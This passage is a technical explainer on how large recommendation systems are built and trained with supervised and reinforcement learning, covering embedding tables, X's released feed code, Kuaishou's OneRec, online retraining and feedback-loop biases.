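# Deep learning recommendation models trained with reinforcement learning on user interactions: how they are built and why they are hard to control

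## What recommendation systems learn from, and what reinforcement learning adds

A recommendation system is software that selects the few items a particular person will see from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. These systems fill video feeds, shop pages and social media timelines. The largest platforms use deep neural networks, which can have billions of adjustable parameters. Engineers train these networks on records of what earlier users clicked, watched and came back for. Some platforms also use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which each choice earns a numerical reward and training makes well-rewarded choices more likely. The network's recommendations then depend heavily on what the records include and what the reward measures.

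### The task and the data

YouTube chooses among many millions of videos for billions of users, according to *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019). Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has a catalogue on the scale of a billion items. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's engineers, puts the load at more than 400,000 requests a second, with less than half a second to answer each one. The screen has room for only a handful of items, sometimes just one. New items that nobody has reacted to yet arrive all the time.

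Recommendation systems learn from two kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is what users say they like or dislike, through star ratings, survey responses or a "not interested" button. Users rarely give it. Chen and colleagues point out that most users have seen only a tiny part of the catalogue and have given an opinion on even less. Implicit feedback is a record of what users do, such as clicking, watching, skipping or returning. It accumulates in huge quantities without anyone having to ask for it, and large platforms mostly train on it. The actions that a platform chooses to count are called engagement. The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback is not entirely clear-cut. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) classes purchases with ratings as explicit feedback, although a purchase is an action rather than a stated opinion.

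Implicit feedback has two weaknesses. A click doesn't show whether the user was later glad to have clicked. The log also contains reactions only to items that an earlier version of the system showed. If that version never showed a user any pottery videos, the log has no evidence on whether the user would have liked them.

### Two ways to train on the same log

The more common approach is supervised prediction. Each row of the log holds a user, an item, some context like the time of day, and an outcome, such as whether the user clicked. Engineers train the network to output a probability for that outcome, penalising it when the probability is far from what happened. Given a new user and a new item, the trained network estimates how likely the user is to click the item. It can also have outputs for likes, replies or long views.

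To turn predicted probabilities into a feed, the platform has to decide how much a probable reply is worth relative to a probable like. It usually does this with a weighted sum, $S = \sum_k w_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the predictions, which are a forecasting task, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement. Training evaluates only the predictions, not how the platform uses them.

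Accurately predicting what a user will buy may be the wrong goal for a recommendation system. *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 2002) gives the example of an electronics shop that can recommend a video camera, with a 0.5 chance of a sale, or a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance. A system that ranks by probability of sale recommends the recorder. But people who buy cameras come back for accessories, so the camera may earn the shop more in the end, even if the first sale is less profitable.

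Shani and colleagues also distinguish the chance that a user picks an item unprompted from the chance that the user picks it once the system has recommended it. A log from a site without recommendations supplies only the first, so they assumed that recommending an item multiplies its unprompted probability by a constant above one and scales down the probabilities of all other items to compensate. This assumption is crude, but it lets the model represent how a recommendation changes what the user does next.

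Reinforcement learning aims to find the way of choosing items that brings the most reward, and a forecast is useful only as far as it helps with that. The terms can be illustrated with someone on a train who opens a short-video app and swipes from clip to clip.

The *state* $s$ is the information the system has at that moment, encoded as a list of numbers: the last clips, how long the person watched each, and the hour. The *action* $a$ is the clip the system shows next. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives every clip in the catalogue a probability of being shown next, and in these systems it is a neural network. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number the system receives after the clip has played, such as the minutes watched. The state then changes, because the person has seen one more clip and may be keener or more bored, and the cycle repeats. This is called a Markov decision process,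 where "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A session produces a whole string of rewards, and the policy needs a single score. The standard recipe adds the rewards up after shrinking the later ones by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The result is the discounted cumulative reward, and the objective is its expected value:

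$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expectation is over all the sessions that could occur when $\pi$ chooses the clips and people react to them. The policy therefore affects the score both by picking the clip at each step and by influencing, through the person's reaction, which states come up afterwards.

Changing only the discount factor can change which clip the system should show, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that people in this state watch a prank compilation for 3 minutes on average, then 1 minute of each of the next two clips. If they are shown the first episode of a baking series instead, they watch it for 2 minutes, then 3 minutes of each of the next two clips. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the prank scores $3 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 4.71$ and the baking episode scores $2 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 7.13$. With $\gamma = 0$, the later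 minutes don't count, and the prank scores higher, 3 to 2. The order changes at a discount factor of about 0.37.

How much the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces later rewards depends on the length of a step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system for promoting new products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao in which one step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.5, so a reward three days away counts for an eighth of its value. It also describes an advertisement-bidding system at Meta with a $\gamma$ of 0.9998 and steps measured in minutes, so the factor compounds to about 0.75 over a full day. Engineers also discount to reduce the variance of the training signal, as Chen and colleagues do, because sums over many later rewards are noisy.

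### One step or many

If $\gamma$ is zero, only the first reward counts, so each recommendation becomes a separate decision, made without regard to later ones. This is a *contextual bandit*, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. It is similar to supervised prediction, because if the platform already had an accurate forecast of the reward for every item, the best one-step policy would be to show the item with the highest forecast. Bandit methods also deal with uncertainty about those rewards. The system finds out what happened only for the item it showed, so it can be useful to show an uncertain item occasionally to learn about it. Chen and colleagues mention successful uses in news recommendation and display advertising. Lin and colleagues exclude bandits from their survey because they consider them different from full reinforcement learning.

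In the many-step case, the user's next state is part of what the training optimises, so a policy scores higher if its recommendations move people into states in which they watch more. The formula has no term for how they got there. A minute watched by someone who discovered a love of baking counts the same as a minute watched by someone who lost their other interests because they were shown too little related to them. One-step training gives no direct credit for either change, because it multiplies every reward after the first by zero, though a one-step system may still change people, as anything they see might.

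Engineers can check whether a problem has many steps in any useful sense. Rawat describes a tool for this in Horizon, Facebook's software platform for building reinforcement learning systems. The tool fits a model of next states and rewards to the logged data. If it finds that nothing in the current state helps predict the next one, there is no sequence to exploit, and reinforcement learning adds nothing to a supervised score. If it finds no feature of the state that both responds to the action and predicts reward, the problem reduces to a bandit problem. The sequence matters for notifications, because some of their value or annoyance comes long after they arrive.

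A deployed system may be labeled "reinforcement learning" whether or not its objective counts later rewards. The objective for YouTube's recommender adds them up. The objective printed in the OneRec report scores each video for a single user and compares it with other videos generated for that user. It includes no later state or discount factor, so it is one-step in form. Rawat notes that the published YouTube experiments do not isolate the effect of looking ahead, so they do not show how much of the gain came from it.

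Lin and colleagues report large advantages for reinforcement learning over supervised methods. On Amazon data for beauty products, three supervised methods reached hit ratios (a measure of how often the recommended list contains an item the user chose) of 8.7 to 9.3 percent, while three reinforcement learning methods reached 14.6 to 15.9 percent. The relative gap was wider on clothing, where no supervised method exceeded 2 percent and the reinforcement learning methods were near 7. These figures are weak evidence about the value of looking ahead, because the methods differ in much besides their training objective and the test uses old data. Shani and colleagues had already objected that such tests measure whether recommendations match what users did anyway, not how users respond to being shown something else. They expected their own decision-making system to score worse on such a test than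 the plain predictor inside it.

### Whose recommendations produced the data

Reinforcement learning methods also differ in where their training data come from. *On-policy* learning trains a policy on its own choices. *Off-policy* learning trains it on choices made by another policy, called the behaviour policy.

A program that learns to play a board game can easily train on-policy, because it can play itself millions of times overnight. A recommender can observe a real reward only by giving a real recommendation to a real user, as Chen and colleagues point out. At YouTube, the data arrive in batches several hours apart, and the network goes through many updates before a new version reaches users. The logs also include the choices of other recommenders that the team does not control. The system therefore has to learn off-policy, from data that its current version did not generate.

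If engineers ignore the mismatch, the new system learns the old system's bias towards certain items along with users' tastes. Suppose the old system showed one clip 900 times and users finished it 90 times, and showed another clip 10 times and users finished it 5 times. Users finished the second clip 50% of the time and the first only 10%. But a method that simply reinforces whatever earned reward in the log would reinforce the first clip more, because the log contains 90 successes for it and only 5 for the second.

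Some systems train on data that are closer to on-policy. Rawat describes how Facebook trained a policy for sending notifications, at first entirely on the logs of the system it was to replace. Facebook then released the policy to a fraction of users and retrained it daily on the data it generated. In the live comparison, the new policy performed as well as the old system at first and improved as its own data came in. In Kuaishou's OneRec, one network proposes videos and a second, the reward model, predicts how the user would respond to each one. Because no user has to watch the videos, fresh data are easy to generate and the learning can be on-policy, but the reward is then also a prediction.

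### Which platforms are known to use it

Shani and colleagues evaluated only the predictive part of their idea because commercial sites were reluctant to run experimental systems live. In Lin and colleagues' collection, papers on reinforcement learning for recommendation are scarce from 2005 to 2017 and multiply from 2018, once researchers had combined it with deep networks.

There is much more research on recommenders trained with reinforcement learning than documentation of their use on live platforms. Rawat calls field applications rare and adequate documentation rarer. The best-known case is YouTube, which has been public since 2018. Its learned policy was only one of several systems that nominated videos, and a separate model arranged the final page. Reinforcement learning has also been documented in Facebook's notifications and Taobao's promotion of new products. Kuaishou reported in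 2025 that its OneRec system was handling about a quarter of its requests.

X is the main published example of the other approach. Its code combines predicted actions in a weighted sum, and according to Li and Gao, the version released in January 2026 replaced the prediction network but kept the sum. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found 13 points in the 2025 version where the running code depends on models, services, lists or settings that the release leaves out. Most other platforms keep their designs confidential, so a feed that isn't on this short list may still use reinforcement learning.

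## How the networks choose and rank items

Running a large network on every item in the catalogue would take far too long for a single request, so most platforms split the work into stages. When someone opens X's For You feed, the servers first look up what that person recently liked, replied to or lingered on. In the retrieval stage, a fast network cuts millions of posts down to a few hundred or a few thousand. Filters then remove posts the person should not see. In the ranking stage, a slower, more accurate network scores the remaining posts. Fixed rules then adjust the order before the feed appears. Both networks need numbers as input, but most of what a platform records about a request is labels.

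### Embedding tables

Some inputs, such as the length of a video, are already numbers. User IDs, post IDs, authors and languages are categories. The digits of an ID carry no meaning, so posts 5,001 and 5,002 may be unrelated. Engineers could represent each post as a list with one entry for every post in the catalogue, putting a one in the post's own entry and zeros in the rest. With a billion posts, each list would have a billion entries, and every pair of posts would be equally different.

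An embedding table replaces that long list with a short one. It has a row for each ID and a fixed number of columns, for example 128, and the row is the ID's embedding. Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*, write the lookup as a multiplication:

$$w_i^{\top} = e_i^{\top} W$$

Here $e_i$ is the long list with its single 1 in place $i$, $W$ is the table, and $w_i$ is its row $i$. In practice the computer skips the multiplication and reads the row directly from memory.

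The rows start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. If the network underestimates the chance that a certain user will finish a certain video, training adjusts both the user's row and the video's row to raise the next estimate. Videos with similar audiences receive similar adjustments and end up with similar rows, even if no one has labelled their topics. When a feature has several values, such as a person's recent videos, the system fetches several rows and typically adds them together, according to *TPU v4* (2023), a paper on Google's machine-learning hardware.

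These tables are huge. *MTrainS* (2023) calculates their memory by multiplying the number of tables, the average number of rows, the numbers per row and the bytes per number. A single table with one billion IDs, 128 numbers per ID and 2 bytes per number takes up 256 GB, and a model may have dozens of tables. *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, reports that the tables in Baidu's advertising system reach 10 TB. It describes the rest of the network as usually shallow and comparatively small. Most of the parameters in such a model are therefore entries in a lookup table, each tied to particular IDs.

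A table with one row per ID would have to grow with every new post. Many systems instead fix the number of rows and use a hash function, a formula that assigns each ID to a row in a scrambled but repeatable way. Some IDs end up on the same row, which is called a collision. Their posts share an embedding, so the network can't tell them apart by ID, and when training adjusts the embedding for one post, it changes for the others too.

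X reduces the problem by using two different hash functions to look up two rows for each ID. The small model it released in May 2026 has a million rows each for users, posts and authors, according to *Phoenix*, the technical documentation for X's recommendation model. If 100 million posts had to share the million post rows, each hash function would put about 100 posts on every row. The chance that two posts share both rows is only about one in a trillion, so the network can distinguish nearly all posts by their combination of rows, though about 5,000 pairs of posts would still share the same combination. Each row would still be a compromise between many unrelated posts. A new post would also start with two rows already trained on other posts, which makes its author's embedding more useful at first than its own.

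### Combining the embeddings

Once the system has fetched the rows, it turns them into a prediction. Facebook's DLRM, which Naumov and colleagues published in 2019, is a clear example of how engineers did this before they adopted transformers. It borrows from matrix factorization, an older method that gives each user and each item a short vector and predicts a rating from their dot product. The dot product is the sum of the two vectors' entries multiplied pair by pair, and it is large when the vectors point the same way.

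DLRM does this for every pair of features. It first passes the numerical inputs through a small stack of ordinary network layers, which compresses them into one vector $x_0$ of the same length as the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$. It then takes the dot product of every pair, puts these numbers next to $x_0$, and feeds the whole list to a second stack of layers:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(\mathrm{MLP}\big(\,[\,x_0;\ \ x_i \cdot x_j \ \text{for all } i<j\,]\,\big)\Big)$$

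MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the second stack, and $\sigma$ converts its output to a probability between 0 and 1. Each row of the public Criteo advertising data set has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, which DLRM turns into 27 vectors, making 351 pairs. One pair might be the site and the advertiser, and its dot product helps the model learn that an advertiser's ads do well on one site and badly on another. Naumov and colleagues argue that interactions among three or more features may not be worth the extra computation. They split the embedding tables across machines because copying them to every machine would take too much memory, but the MLP layers are small enough to copy.

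This design handles a person's history poorly because it loses the order of events. The Facebook models listed in *DeepRecSys* (2020) fetch about 80 rows from each table and add them up. Someone who watched 40 football clips and then 40 baking clips therefore gets the same vector as someone who watched the same baking clips first, although the two probably want to watch different things next.

Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, give each past event its own position in the input, and engineers add a vector for the position so that the order affects the result. In an operation called attention, the network computes a weighted average at every position of the vectors at the other positions, with larger weights for vectors that match better in a way it has learned. When the network scores a cake video, it can put most of the weight on the baking clips in the person's history and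 little on the football clips. The sequence of events replaces many of the summary features that engineers used to design by hand, such as counts of likes per topic.

### Retrieval with two towers

X's published code shows how a current feed uses these parts. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the company released it on 20 January 2026, ten days after Elon Musk promised to publish the code and update it every four weeks. Larger updates followed on 15 May and 13 August. X (2026) describes the pipeline in the repository's main documentation, and a public copy of the May version is available.

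Candidates for the feed come from two main sources. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory, sorted by author, and returns those from accounts the person follows. Phoenix searches posts from the whole platform for ones the person might like. The May update also has sources for advertisements, topics and accounts to follow.

Phoenix retrieves posts with two networks, called towers, that take separate inputs. The user tower runs the person's history through a transformer and averages the result into one vector. The candidate tower uses only two layers to turn each post and its author into a vector of the same length, according to *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a walkthrough of the January code. Both towers scale their vectors to length one, so the dot product of a user's vector and a post's vector measures only how closely their directions agree. If a user's vector is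 (0.6, 0.8), a post at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a post at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the first post is the better match.

Because a post's vector doesn't depend on the user, the system can compute it once and store it. Each request then needs one run of the user tower and a search for the nearest stored vectors, which approximate methods can do without comparing the user with every post. X's demonstration picks 200 posts out of 537,000 about sport, all from a six-hour window. This approach is fast, but it combines information about the user and the post only in the final dot product. The network can't compare a detail of the post with a particular event in the user's history, so a second network has to evaluate the selected posts more closely.

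Before ranking, a series of filters removes duplicates, the person's own posts, posts they have already seen, paywalled posts they can't open, posts by authors they blocked, and posts containing words they muted. The filters also remove old posts, with a limit of 48 hours in the August version, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Some platforms use a lighter ranking model here, but the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found none in X's code.

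### Ranking by predicted actions

X's ranker is a transformer whose code comes from Grok-1, a language model that xAI released earlier. The inputs listed in *Phoenix* are the actions the user took on earlier posts, the part of the app in which each post appeared, and the hashed IDs of the user, the posts and their authors. The text of the post isn't among them. The ranker's information about a post comes from the post's ID and its author's ID, through embeddings learned from earlier reactions. A separate service called Grox examines the content to detect spam and rule violations and to assign categories.

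The released ranker handles 127 past posts and 64 candidates at a time. It restricts attention in a way that X calls candidate isolation. The positions for the user and the history can all attend to one another. A candidate can attend only to the user, the history and itself. X chose this so that a post's score wouldn't depend on which other posts were in the batch, and so that it could store and reuse scores.

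Candidate isolation also means that the ranker can't score the feed as a whole. If five candidates contain the same joke, each gets the score it would have received alone, even though the person will have read the other four before reaching the fifth. X has to handle repetition with rules applied after scoring.

For each candidate the ranker outputs one probability per action. X's documentation lists fifteen actions:

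- liking, replying, reposting, quoting and sharing the post
- clicking on it, opening the author's profile, watching the video, expanding a photo and lingering on the post
- following the author
- choosing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post

The January code predicts eighteen probabilities, because it also includes sharing by direct message, sharing by copied link and clicks on a quoted post. It also predicts viewing time, as a number rather than a probability. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, since a person can both like a post and reply to it. Recommendation models predicted many actions before they adopted the transformer design. *DeepRecSys* lists a YouTube ranker with a separate three-layer prediction network for each task. In X's version, all the actions share one transformer and separate only at the last step, so predictions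 of rare actions such as reports can use what the network has learned from millions of likes.

According to the walkthrough of the January code, a post's score changes as likes accumulate because the model receives current engagement counts. But X's own documentation doesn't list these counts among the ranker's inputs, although the May version does fetch them for each candidate. A popular post could still gain indirectly, as continued training adjusts its embedding.

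A weighted sum turns the probabilities into a single score, and rules then adjust it. In the August configuration, a decay factor of 0.5, with a floor of 0.25, lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and posts from accounts the person doesn't follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75. A component called VMRanker rearranges the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Another rule lifts posts by little-known authors towards roughly fifteenth place. In the current settings it applies to posts less than a day old, with thresholds of 1,000 views and 1,000 followers, though Antipov notes that some values vary between experimental groups. Final checks remove spam and violent posts, with stricter standards for authors the person doesn't follow, and keep only the highest-scoring post from each conversation.

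### What X released and what it held back

X claims that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. The ranker's inputs fit the claim about features, but the August release makes the claim about heuristics harder to accept. In January, *X just open sourced its algorithm* described the new code as a transformer with "a handful of pipes around it", replacing an older system full of separate services written in the programming language Scala. Antipov lists one of those services, SimClusters, as a current source of posts from outside the person's network. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that about 24 percent of the August code is Scala. The public copy of the May version contains only Rust and Python. The system probably looked simple to commentators in January partly because X had left some of it out.

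The model that X released in May is a small version of its production model. The main documentation lists embeddings of 256 numbers and two transformer layers, while the *Phoenix* documentation lists 128 numbers and four layers. The file sizes fit either description, because three million rows take up the listed 1.4 GB whether each holds 128 numbers of four bytes or 256 numbers of two bytes. The ranker's network weights fill 3 MB, so its embedding tables are more than 400 times larger. X trained the small model on live engagement data and released a snapshot from one point in time. In May it described the production model only as having more layers and wider embeddings.

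The January and May releases included the formula for the weighted sum but not the production weights. X published those weights in August, along with the code for training and serving Phoenix. According to *What's missing*, a set of anonymous notes on the code, X still hasn't released the production model's trained parameters, the stored post vectors that the model searches, the advertising auction or the way X assembles a person's action history. An outsider can therefore follow how the feed handles a request but can't compute a particular person's feed.

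### Generating an item instead of scoring a list

Kuaishou's OneRec system replaces the separate retrieval and ranking stages with one network, which takes in a person's history and produces the identifier of a video, much as a language model produces a word. Kuaishou's engineers complained that the retrieval and ranking models in the old pipeline could conflict even when they had the same objective, because they differed in structure and size. They also complained that over half of the serving resources went to storage and moving data, and that the ranking models used only 4.6 percent of their processors' theoretical capacity in training and 11.2 percent when answering requests. According to the company's own measurements in the *OneRec Technical Report*, OneRec uses 23.7 percent in training and 28.8 percent when answering requests, and its running costs are about a tenth of the old system's.

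A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary with one token for each of a billion videos would be far too large, and it would be out of date within minutes. OneRec therefore gives each video a semantic ID of three tokens, built in two steps.

The first step represents the video as four vectors. A model that handles both images and text processes the caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames, and a second network compresses the result into these vectors. Training then moves the vectors of videos that attract the same users closer together. The engineers also train the vectors so that the caption can be reproduced from them, because matching audiences alone could lose information about the video's content.

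The second step turns these vectors into tokens by clustering what is left over each time, a method known as residual K-means. K-means is an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of groups and computes the centre of each. Kuaishou's engineers run it on all the videos, and the number of the nearest centre becomes a video's first token. They subtract that centre from the video's vectors, which leaves a remainder, and cluster the remainders of all videos to get the second token. A third round gives the third token. For a video with remainder $R^{(l)}$ in round $l$, and centres $c_k^{(l)}$,

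$$s^{(l)} = \arg\min_k \big\lVert R^{(l)} - c_k^{(l)} \big\rVert, \qquad R^{(l+1)} = R^{(l)} - c_{s^{(l)}}^{(l)}$$

Suppose, with ordinary numbers in place of vectors, that a video sits at 7.3 and the centres in the first round are 0, 5 and 10. The nearest is 5, the second centre, so the first token is 2 and 2.3 is left over. The centres in the next round are −2, 0 and 2, so the second token is 3 and 0.3 is left. The centres in the last round are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the third token is also 3 and nothing is left. The video's ID is (2, 3, 3). A video at 6.9 would differ only in the third token. With real videos, the first token stands for a broad group and the later ones narrow it down, so a new video shares tokens with older ones that the network has already trained on.

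Kuaishou tested this method with 8,192 centres in each round, which allows about 550 billion different IDs. There are far fewer videos than IDs, so the network can generate an ID that doesn't belong to any video.

The network that produces the IDs has two halves. The encoder processes the user's data, which has four parts: basic facts such as age and gender, the last 20 videos, up to 256 videos the person engaged with strongly, and a lifelong history of up to 100,000 videos. The lifelong history is too long for attention, so the system groups similar videos, represents each group by one video, and compresses the result to 128 vectors. Together, the four parts take up 405 positions in the encoder.

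The decoder starts from a blank marker and produces the three tokens in turn. At each step it attends to the encoder's output and to the tokens it has already chosen. The probability of a video is the product of three probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{video} \mid \text{user}) = P(s^{(1)} \mid \text{user}) \; P(s^{(2)} \mid s^{(1)}, \text{user}) \; P(s^{(3)} \mid s^{(1)}, s^{(2)}, \text{user})$$

OneRec's model is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense because it gives every ID a probability. X's pipeline has no such probabilities because it sorts posts by score. To find good videos quickly, OneRec uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial IDs at each step. In production it generates 512 candidates per request, and a reward model can then choose among them.

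Kuaishou trained the network in four sizes, with half of the layers in the encoder and half in the decoder:

| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per position | Expert networks (total / active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 4 | 128 | none |
| 121 million | 8 | 1,024 | none |
| 935 million | 8 | 1,024 | 24 / 2, in the decoder |
| 2.6 billion | 24 | 1,024 | 24 / 4, in both halves |

The expert networks are parallel blocks of which only a few run for any one token, so the model can have more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Larger versions predicted the logged videos better. In the largest one, the engineers tried replacing the embedding table for past videos with the same three-token IDs, which gave equal or slightly better results. A table with 1,024 two-byte numbers for each of a billion videos would take 2 TB, while three sets of 8,192 tokens, also with 1,024 numbers per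 token, need about 50 MB.

Kuaishou's logs supply about 18 billion training examples a day, each with a user's history and the three tokens of a video. The 935-million-parameter model stopped improving much after about 100 billion examples (300 billion tokens), which is less than six days of logs. Most of the improvement came in the first 10 billion examples. The older recommender had chosen all of the videos in these examples, and Kuaishou's engineers concede that a model trained only to predict them can't outperform that recommender.

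## How the system is retrained on the data it produces

Once a new model is live, most new log entries record users' reactions to what the system picked, and engineers train the next version on those entries. On large platforms, this cycle can take only minutes.

### From a view to an updated model

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes how ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built such a cycle. When the system shows a clip, it saves the features it used to score the clip, such as the user's recent history. If the user likes the clip, the app logs the like as a separate record. A program called the joiner matches the two records by a key unique to the request, and the pair becomes a training example. The features have to be saved when the clip is shown, because a history looked up later might already contain the like that the network is supposed to predict.

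Some actions arrive days after the features, so the joiner keeps recent features in memory and older ones on disk, and checks both when an action comes in. Monolith also discards many of the examples without a positive action, because they can outnumber the positive ones by orders of magnitude. A network that trains on only one in ten of the unclicked examples predicts odds of a click that are ten times too high, so the system scales them back down when it answers requests.

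Training machines read the examples as they arrive and adjust the parameters. Every few minutes, Monolith sends the serving machines only the embedding rows that have changed since the last transfer, because ByteDance's models usually take up several terabytes, too much to copy that often. For 100,000 changed rows of 1,024 numbers, the transfer is about 400 MB. The other weights change more slowly, and Monolith transfers them once a day.

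*Inherit4Rec* (2026) writes the general scheme as

$$C_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(C_t;\, \mathcal{B}_{t+1})$$

where $C_t$ is the saved state of the model after time window $t$, $\mathcal{B}_{t+1}$ is the next batch of logged interactions, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the training update. The model doesn't start again from scratch. Older interactions affect it only through the parameters and training state they left behind.

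To find out how much frequent transfers help, Liu and colleagues used a week of Criteo's public ad-click data. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. A model that stopped learning after five days scored about 79.4 percent on the last two. With updates every five hours it scored 79.66, and with updates every half hour 79.80. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC over batch training by 14 to 18 percent on each of seven days. The paper doesn't give the age of the batch-trained model, so it's hard to tell how much of this far larger gain came from updating every few minutes rather than, say, every day.

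Recent industrial papers describe much the same cycle. In *CS3* (2026), the system holds logs until their labels arrive, trains on them in real time, and periodically transfers the updates to the live system. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes training first on stored data, then on a stream with a delay of minutes. *Memory Layer* (2026) reports cutting the delay for embedding updates from about five minutes to about 20 seconds. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) combines small adjustments on the serving machines with a full transfer every hour, and reserves complete retraining for changes such as a new architecture. Some platforms update less often. Su, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) that most industrial models trained on large batches of logs and went live daily or a few times a day.

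Kuaishou also keeps training OneRec on live data, leaving out the half of sessions with the shortest play time. In its live-stream advertising system, which *TAGR* (2026) describes, the network that generates recommendations and the reward model that scores them learn from the same data stream. A distortion in that data can therefore affect both the recommendations and the scores meant to evaluate them.

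### Labels that arrive late

A like usually comes within seconds or minutes, but a conversion, the advertising term for a purchase or another action that the advertiser pays for, can come hours or even weeks after the click (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*). Suppose someone clicks on an advertisement for a tent on Monday and buys the tent on Friday. A network trained on Tuesday learns that the click led to nothing. Waiting until Friday to train avoids this error, but then the network learns about Monday's customers four days late.

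*MTL-MHOL* (2026) gives the network several outputs, each predicting whether a conversion will happen within a different period after the click. A click without a conversion counts as a negative example for a period only once that period is over. *TWICE* (2026) trains the main predictor after a short wait and uses later conversions to update a separate model of conversion delays.

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) uses about 16 million Criteo clicks, with conversion delays of up to 30 days, to measure how much worse a model performs when it is trained before late conversions arrive. A simple model that treated every missing conversion as a negative after a short wait scored about 2 AUC points below one trained on the final labels. The gap closed when the wait reached 30 days. Waiting could only help in this test because the data set was fixed, whereas in a live system the model would also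 have become outdated during the wait.

### Exposure, position and popularity

Even when every logged item has its label, the log is a poor sample of what people would like. One reason is exposure bias, meaning that the log has no reactions to items the system never showed.

People also click more on items near the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates published measurements of this effect with the factor $n^{-0.8}$ for position $n$. With this factor, the second item gets 57 percent of the clicks it would get in first place, and the tenth gets 16 percent. A model that ignores position treats this as a difference in quality. The problem is probably milder in short-video apps that fill the screen with one clip at a time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System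 Interventions* (2026) contrasts such a feed with Amazon, where shoppers can pass over a suggestion without considering it.

Popularity bias concerns how much data the system has about each item. At ByteDance, a popular ID may appear in the data millions of times and an unpopular one no more than ten. Monolith doesn't give an ID an embedding row until it has appeared a set number of times, and it deletes rows that have been inactive for too long. Liu and colleagues argue that this filtering doesn't hurt the model, because a row with so little data would be badly trained anyway. That may be true of average accuracy, but accuracy on live traffic mostly reflects items the system already shows often, and a new clip still has to get its first views without an embedding of its own.

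### How a lucky start can last

Suppose two clips, A and B, each get clicks from 10 percent of the people who see them in first place. In the first round, the system shows each clip in first place to 100 people. A gets 13 clicks and B gets 7. Chance alone produces a gap at least this large about one time in five. After that, the system puts the clip with the higher estimated click rate first for 1,000 people per round. The table shows how the estimates change, assuming that later clicks arrive at exactly the expected rate.

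| After round | A, shown first | B, if never shown again | B, if always shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 of 100 = 13.0% | 7 of 100 = 7.0% | 7 of 100 = 7.0% |
| 2 | 113 of 1,100 = 10.3% | 7 of 100 = 7.0% | 64 of 1,100 = 5.8% |
| 3 | 213 of 2,100 = 10.1% | 7 of 100 = 7.0% | 121 of 2,100 = 5.8% |
| 4 | 313 of 3,100 = 10.1% | 7 of 100 = 7.0% | 178 of 3,100 = 5.7% |

The estimate for A started too high and was corrected by more data, but the estimate for B started so low that the system stopped collecting the data that would have corrected it. If B's true rate were 12 percent, the second and third columns would look the same. Showing both clips doesn't help if the model ignores position, because B gets fewer clicks in the lower place and the model attributes the difference to the clip itself.

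Real networks also learn from similar items, so B could recover if clips like it did well. But the mechanism is general, and *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how it compounds, with popular items becoming more dominant and groups of users who generate less data getting worse recommendations.

### Simulated loops

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one item they hadn't picked before, weighing their preference for it against its position in the list. The first ten rounds ran without a trained recommender. In each of the next 90 rounds, the system retrained on all the choices so far.

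The researchers then paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. They compared this overlap with the overlap the same pair would have had under perfect recommendations. With constant retraining, every method except random ordering pushed the overlap above this ideal level, and it kept rising without a matching gain for the users. When the system trained only once, the excess was slight and soon disappeared. Users whose choices converged most also tended to benefit least from them.

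The simulated users knew, on average, 98 percent of an item's value to them before choosing it. A recommender can do little to help such users, so the lack of a gain is weaker evidence about a catalogue of a billion videos than the excess overlap is. Chaney and colleagues also found in a preliminary test that reweighting the logged data could reduce the overlap and increase the benefit to users.

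In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied a loop in which recommendations change the user's interests as well as the data. They write a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$ as a number $\mu_t(a)$. They call the interest weakly degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started, even if it sometimes comes back, and strongly degenerate if it tends to plus or minus infinity.

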